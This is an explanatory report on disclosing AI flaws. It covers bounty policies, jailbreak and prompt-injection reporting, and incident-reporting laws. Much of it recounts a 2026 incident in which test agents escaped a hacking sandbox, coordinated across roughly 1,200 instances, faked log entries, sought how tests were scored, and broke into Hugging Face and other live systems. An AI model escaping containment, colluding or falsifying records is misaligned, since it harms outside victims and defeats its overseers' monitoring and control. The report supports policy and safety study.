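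Companies that did mention AI flaws disagreed about which ones to accept.

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to someone else's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

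The clerk's report would belong in the last row. Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that broke a familiar security rule or threatened their own property. Only about 5 percent accepted reports of discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, though these problems made up 41 percent of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the companies. The gap is still wide even though the incident figures come largely from news stories, which probably cover offensive chatbots more often than quiet data leaks.

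### Bounties, safe harbors and public tests

OpenAI was one of the eight companies with a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems outside its security bounty. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions or leak a user's information, exposure of the company's secrets, and ways around its account controls. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that could directly harm users, if it can take a specific step to fix them.

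Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks since 2024, at first through an invitation-only programme. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions. In one trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype defence, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. In a public test of a later version in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight stages, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the prototype also refused too many harmless questions. But the public test found failures, which is some evidence that a bounty can work for jailbreaks if the developer defines success clearly.

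HackerOne's AI safe harbor covers research on unexpected behaviour as well as security. A company that adopts it can show a banner on its HackerOne profile, so researchers know they are covered before they start. Developers' own terms can be narrower. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the minimum action needed to prove a vulnerability. That rule suits server flaws, which a single request may be enough to prove, but the clerk needed 100 requests to measure how often the assistant was wrong.

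The DEF CON hacker conference has held two large public tests of AI models. In 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make eight companies' models misbehave, producing over 17,000 conversations. Discussions there led to a proposed disclosure process for flaws outside the usual definition of a vulnerability, according to AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*. The organisers tried parts of it in 2024, when 495 people tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants received a document stating what the model was for and had to support their reports with statistics. They could win money by showing that this document needed to change, so a successful report might lead to a clearer warning without any change to the model.

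Sven Cattell, who ran both events, came to think that people trust testing before release too much. In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, he argues that a developer should do its best before release and then respond well to the mistakes others find. Karger and Schell reached a similar view of testing in 1974, but they wanted a provably secure design, which nobody knows how to build for a large AI model.

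### Repeating a flaw and repairing it

Vera's request returned the wrong file every time, but the clerk's assistant makes its mistake only 12 percent of the time. If an engineer tries the clerk's request five times, the chance of seeing no mistake is 0.88⁵, or 53 percent, so he may reject a true report. With 25 tries, he has a 96 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

Supporters of flaw disclosure would handle an intermittent flaw by reporting how often it appears. Software engineers already deal with such flaws, including ones that appear only when two events happen in an unlucky order. But someone still has to decide how often a flaw must appear to count. OpenAI pays for reports of an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works 20 percent of the time wouldn't qualify, but it could still hijack about 200 agents if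 used against 1,000. A high threshold saves time on triage but excludes some serious flaws.

Repairs are harder to adapt to AI models. Marlow closed the Paperbarn flaw with three lines of code, and anyone could check that the new version rejected the bad request. If Orrin retrains its model and the clerk then finds 3 mistakes in 100 tries, the flaw is rarer but still there. The retraining may also have changed answers to questions that nobody thought to test again. Piao and colleagues report that OpenAI has said model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The security company Preamble says in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that it told OpenAI about prompt injection in May 2022, and that the weakness was still there months later when other researchers made it famous.

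A company can often repair the product without perfecting the model. Marlow could show the relevant sentence of the minutes beside each summary. A company worried about leaks could stop its assistant from sending files to strangers, so tricking the model would achieve less. These changes are ordinary patches, and a company that runs its own service avoids most of the remediation lag. Retraining is better seen as reducing risk, and the developer should publish the failure rate before and after.

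### When many models share a flaw

A jailbreak written for one model may work on others, because developers use similar data and designs. In 2008 the main DNS developers could meet in one room and agree on a repair that worked for all of them. AI developers might each need a different defence and finish at different times. A flaw in a model can also affect many companies whose products use that model, and the person who finds the flaw may not know who they are. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could have the same flaw.

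CERT/CC thinks its existing process can handle much of this. Reports from the new website can go to VINCE, where CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI incident team review them and, if warranted, contact the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a problem in one model isn't "looking across all the vendors" for the same weakness. CERT/CC can check the other vendors. It can also issue CVE numbers and public notes so that customers hear about the problem.

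Reporting to CERT/CC is a good option for a security flaw in a component that many AI products use. It is a weaker option for jailbreaks, because CERT/CC can't make a company fix something that the company's own policy excludes. CERT/CC would also have to find time for these reports while AI tools are sending it more reports about ordinary software.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. A developer can publish a safer version but can't delete or change the copies that people already have. Old copies of Log4j caused a similar problem, but most of their owners wanted the patch once they knew they needed it. If the flaw is that a model helps with a crime, the people most likely to commit it have good reason to keep the old version.

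The centre that Longpre and Appel propose would also notify the websites that distribute models. A website could add a warning or remove the file, and honest companies could move to the new version. That would help when a flaw hurts the model's own users, as in the clerk's case, and would make a dangerous model harder for newcomers to find. But anyone who already had the model would still have it, so tests for dangerous abilities are most useful before release.

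### Who decides what counts as a flaw

In June 2025, a flaw called EchoLeak received the number CVE-2025-32711. It could have let an outsider obtain a company's private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Although the case involved a language model, nobody had to debate whether the flaw was a vulnerability, because an outsider should not be able to read a company's private data.

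The clerk's report couldn't get a CVE number because, although the assistant told her something false, nobody gained access to anything or interfered with the system. Without a shared number, other companies that use Orrin's model can't easily tell whether their customers are describing the same problem. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a separate process for such cases. Developers would state what a model is meant to do, and an independent panel would settle disputes about whether an output is a flaw.

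Bounty hunters have complained since Netscape that vendors judge reports about their own products, so a panel would be an improvement. But the panel would still depend on the developer's statement of what its model is for. If Orrin wrote that its model was "not intended for official records", the panel might have to reject the clerk's report, even though Marlow was selling the model to town councils for that use. Some outputs are also harder to judge than a miscounted vote. Reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer on abortion is biased, and Longpre and colleagues accept that any list of harms reflects particular views about acceptable behaviour.

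### What publication achieves

After Vera published the Paperbarn flaw, the clinic could install the patch or disconnect its server. But if a researcher publishes a prompt that makes a model give useful advice on biological weapons, ordinary users have nothing to install or switch off. People who want the advice can use the prompt immediately, and it may work on other companies' models too. Eric Rescorla doubted that finding software flaws did more good than harm, and his argument is stronger for AI models because the fix may be incomplete.

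Supporters of disclosure reply that it doesn't have to be complete or immediate. Developers and government agencies could receive the full report, while the public learns later the kind of failure and how often it occurred. A laboratory supplier could use such a warning to check orders more carefully without seeing the prompt. Complete secrecy would also let developers put off repairs, as software vendors did in the early 1990s.

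Longpre and Appel would let their coordination centre set the publication date and consider requests for more time. The centre would have to decide what to do if the model still fails when the deadline arrives. It could publish the failure rate and the developer's response but withhold the prompt, which would keep some pressure on the developer. Other researchers then couldn't check the rate, so the centre would need its own testers.

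## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the sharing of AI incidents

The clerk's report about her assistant concerned harm that might come later, but developers also have to decide whom to tell when an AI system has already harmed an outsider. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

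### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission | That team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents disable an internal server | Its security staff, who miss the wider problem |
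| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server and resumes its hacking tests | The same staff |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public and the police |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack, a day after a security alert | OpenAI, which then tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part | Everyone |
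| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Everyone |

The victim therefore went public before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Even within OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July server failure did not know what the other team had seen in May. Ordinary flaw disclosure worked better. By 8 July OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes the server software, about one of the flaws the agents had used.

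Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face staff wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. OpenAI later gave them access to its models without those filters.

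In its first statement, OpenAI did not say what data the agents had reached, how long they had been inside or which software had failed. Its account of how they got into Hugging Face also differed from the one Hugging Face had given. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 28 July. OpenAI later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends such corrections if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point.

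Two other cases took longer to be disclosed. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the live systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Anthropic found the incidents by checking 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a route open.

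### What a 72-hour rule would have changed

No 72-hour reporting rule covered these events. The table applies one hypothetically, counting the 72 hours from when a company had good reason to believe something reportable had happened.

| Case | Clock starts | Report due | First notice to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as victim | 13 July at the latest | 16 July | 16 July or earlier |
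| OpenAI's server failure | 5 July | 8 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 21 July at the latest |
| Medicare portal | Some day in August | 4 August to 3 September | 10 September |

OpenAI met the deadline for the attack itself but missed the Medicare deadline by at least a week, and perhaps by more than a month, depending on when in August it found out.

A report on the server failure would have been due three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI's security staff would have reported a damaged server and some exposed passwords, because that is what they thought they had. An official could have connected the failure with the May sightings only if somebody had reported those too.

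A reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of an incident also does not require the company to look for incidents, so a developer that never searched its records would never miss the deadline. Anthropic's time to report would have started when its reviewers recognised a real victim in the old records, which could have been months after the test.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the attack. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

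OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of agents' work, which it had chosen itself. They asked for more, and by their third visit they had about 1,300, which they believe cover well over 95 percent of the agents' known messages to one another. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. They also thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said in its first statement that the agents were looking for the answers.

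OpenAI still controlled much of what they could examine:

- It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the sightings in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- It agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. None covered its safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for repair.
- It had locked away the main model involved, so the investigators could not test it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.
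- It could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, except where they noted it.

So the investigators could not ask why the warning in May led to no action, the most important question for disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its account of the missed signs on OpenAI's own report. The investigators had not seen that report before it was published and did not check it.

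The three investigators had too much evidence to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The investigators caught their AI agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. About 7 percent of the records contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small trial.

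Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgements during editing. The NTSB has less reason to worry, since it can investigate a crash without an invitation and publish without the airline's consent. Even the Cyber Safety Review Board, which depended on companies to cooperate, criticised Microsoft's security culture and public statements. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the equivalent questions about OpenAI.

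### Better terms, and what they left out

In October METR got stronger terms from Anthropic, which had also asked it to investigate the Claude incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks or incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication, still applied to a METR review published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing.

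The first large report under the new arrangement was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the break-ins. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outside evaluators are useful because a company cannot publish everything. That is reasonable for trade secrets, but legally privileged material is also off limits, which is less reassuring given how Target's lawyers used privilege after its breach. Anthropic also still chooses its evaluators.

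### What the law requires

Three jurisdictions have passed laws on reporting AI incidents.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar list | 72 hours |
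| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | The same, and serious cyber breaches | 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cyber breach |

California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property
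- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last of these could plausibly apply, and OpenAI could dispute each part of it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Developers send their reports to the state's emergency services office and risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

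In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get around other people's security, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) and Diario TI. This would address the failure in May more directly than a shorter deadline would, but it would not by itself require developers to report what they find.

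The European definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice adds cyber breaches and gives developers five days to report them, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July if the period began on 20 July. But the act regulates models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the main model used in the attack. Its duty to report might therefore have depended on the 5 percent of attackers that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission could not fine developers under these provisions until 2 August 2026, and reports to its AI Office are not public.

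### Sharing without a legal duty

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has had an agreement since March 2025 under which members share information about threats, flaws and worrying abilities. It works somewhat like the banks' sharing centre and has the same drawback, that non-members learn of a danger only if a member tells them.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are public databases open to anyone, but they rely mostly on news reports, so they would have recorded the attack on Hugging Face in July and missed the sightings in May. Mitre has accepted confidential reports of attacks on AI systems since 2024.

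A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would cover more. An Nvidia-led group of more than 120 organisations published the plans on 4 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists the draft principles, which include confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt warnings to those affected, joint analysis, and a governing body that no single vendor controls. SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules based on its findings. When it was announced, SAFE was a draft open for comment and had no record of receiving reports. Like an ISAC, it would have to deal with free-riders.

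In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) wants a centre where the government and AI companies would combine what they know about threats. Her example is the government's 12 June order that Anthropic withdraw two models, which the government allowed back on 30 June. She calls the handling a "pickup game" because the two sides had no agreed facts or procedure. She is mainly worried about hostile states and criminals misusing models, especially in biology, where much of the evidence is classified. A centre built for that purpose could tell developers things they cannot find out themselves, but it might have little interest in a test agent that went beyond its permitted limits.

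### Whether there is anything to share

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who also criticised Gold Eagle, told Infosecurity Magazine that SAFE is needed because agents' failures leave "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Agents also behave differently from run to run, so there is no signature to look for.

The July attack only partly supports him. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's release notes list eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI. Anyone who runs the same server software could install the patch to guard against agents or human intruders, but it cannot remove the agents' tendency to look for another way out.

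Other developers can still use a description of the conditions that produced the behaviour. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved. It also found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its existing monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had covered these tests. Another developer can check its own tests for impossible tasks and monitor them without seeing OpenAI's code. OpenAI made these measurements itself, so an exchange would be more useful if its members repeated them.

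Krell also thinks near misses would be the most valuable incidents to share, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. The events of May are good evidence for this. If OpenAI had circulated an account of them, other companies could have checked their tests two months earlier, and writing it might have forced OpenAI's own teams to tell each other what they had seen.

Deciding what to count is hard. METR (2026) set an example by publishing two near misses of its own, a stolen access key in March and a failed attempt to reach its data in May. By the usual definition, though, the key theft was an incident, because the thieves used the key to run up a bill. Agents also probe far more often than people do. Anthropic's three cases came from six runs, or about one run in 23,500, and harmless probes are presumably much more common. An exchange that accepted reports of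 every probe could end up like CERT/CC in 2003, with a total too large to mean anything.

Reports would be more informative if developers also gave the number of runs. Suppose one company reports 20 near misses from 200,000 runs and another reports 5 from 10,000. The second company's agents misbehave five times as often, even though it reports fewer near misses. None of the laws or working schemes regularly collects near misses from every large developer along with the number of runs, the safeguards in use and how long it took someone to notice.

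None of them is set up to pass a victim's evidence to every developer whose agents might be responsible, either. Hugging Face had logs of the attack by 16 July but did not know whose agent had carried it out. OpenAI had the matching records but did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, the day after its own alarm went off.
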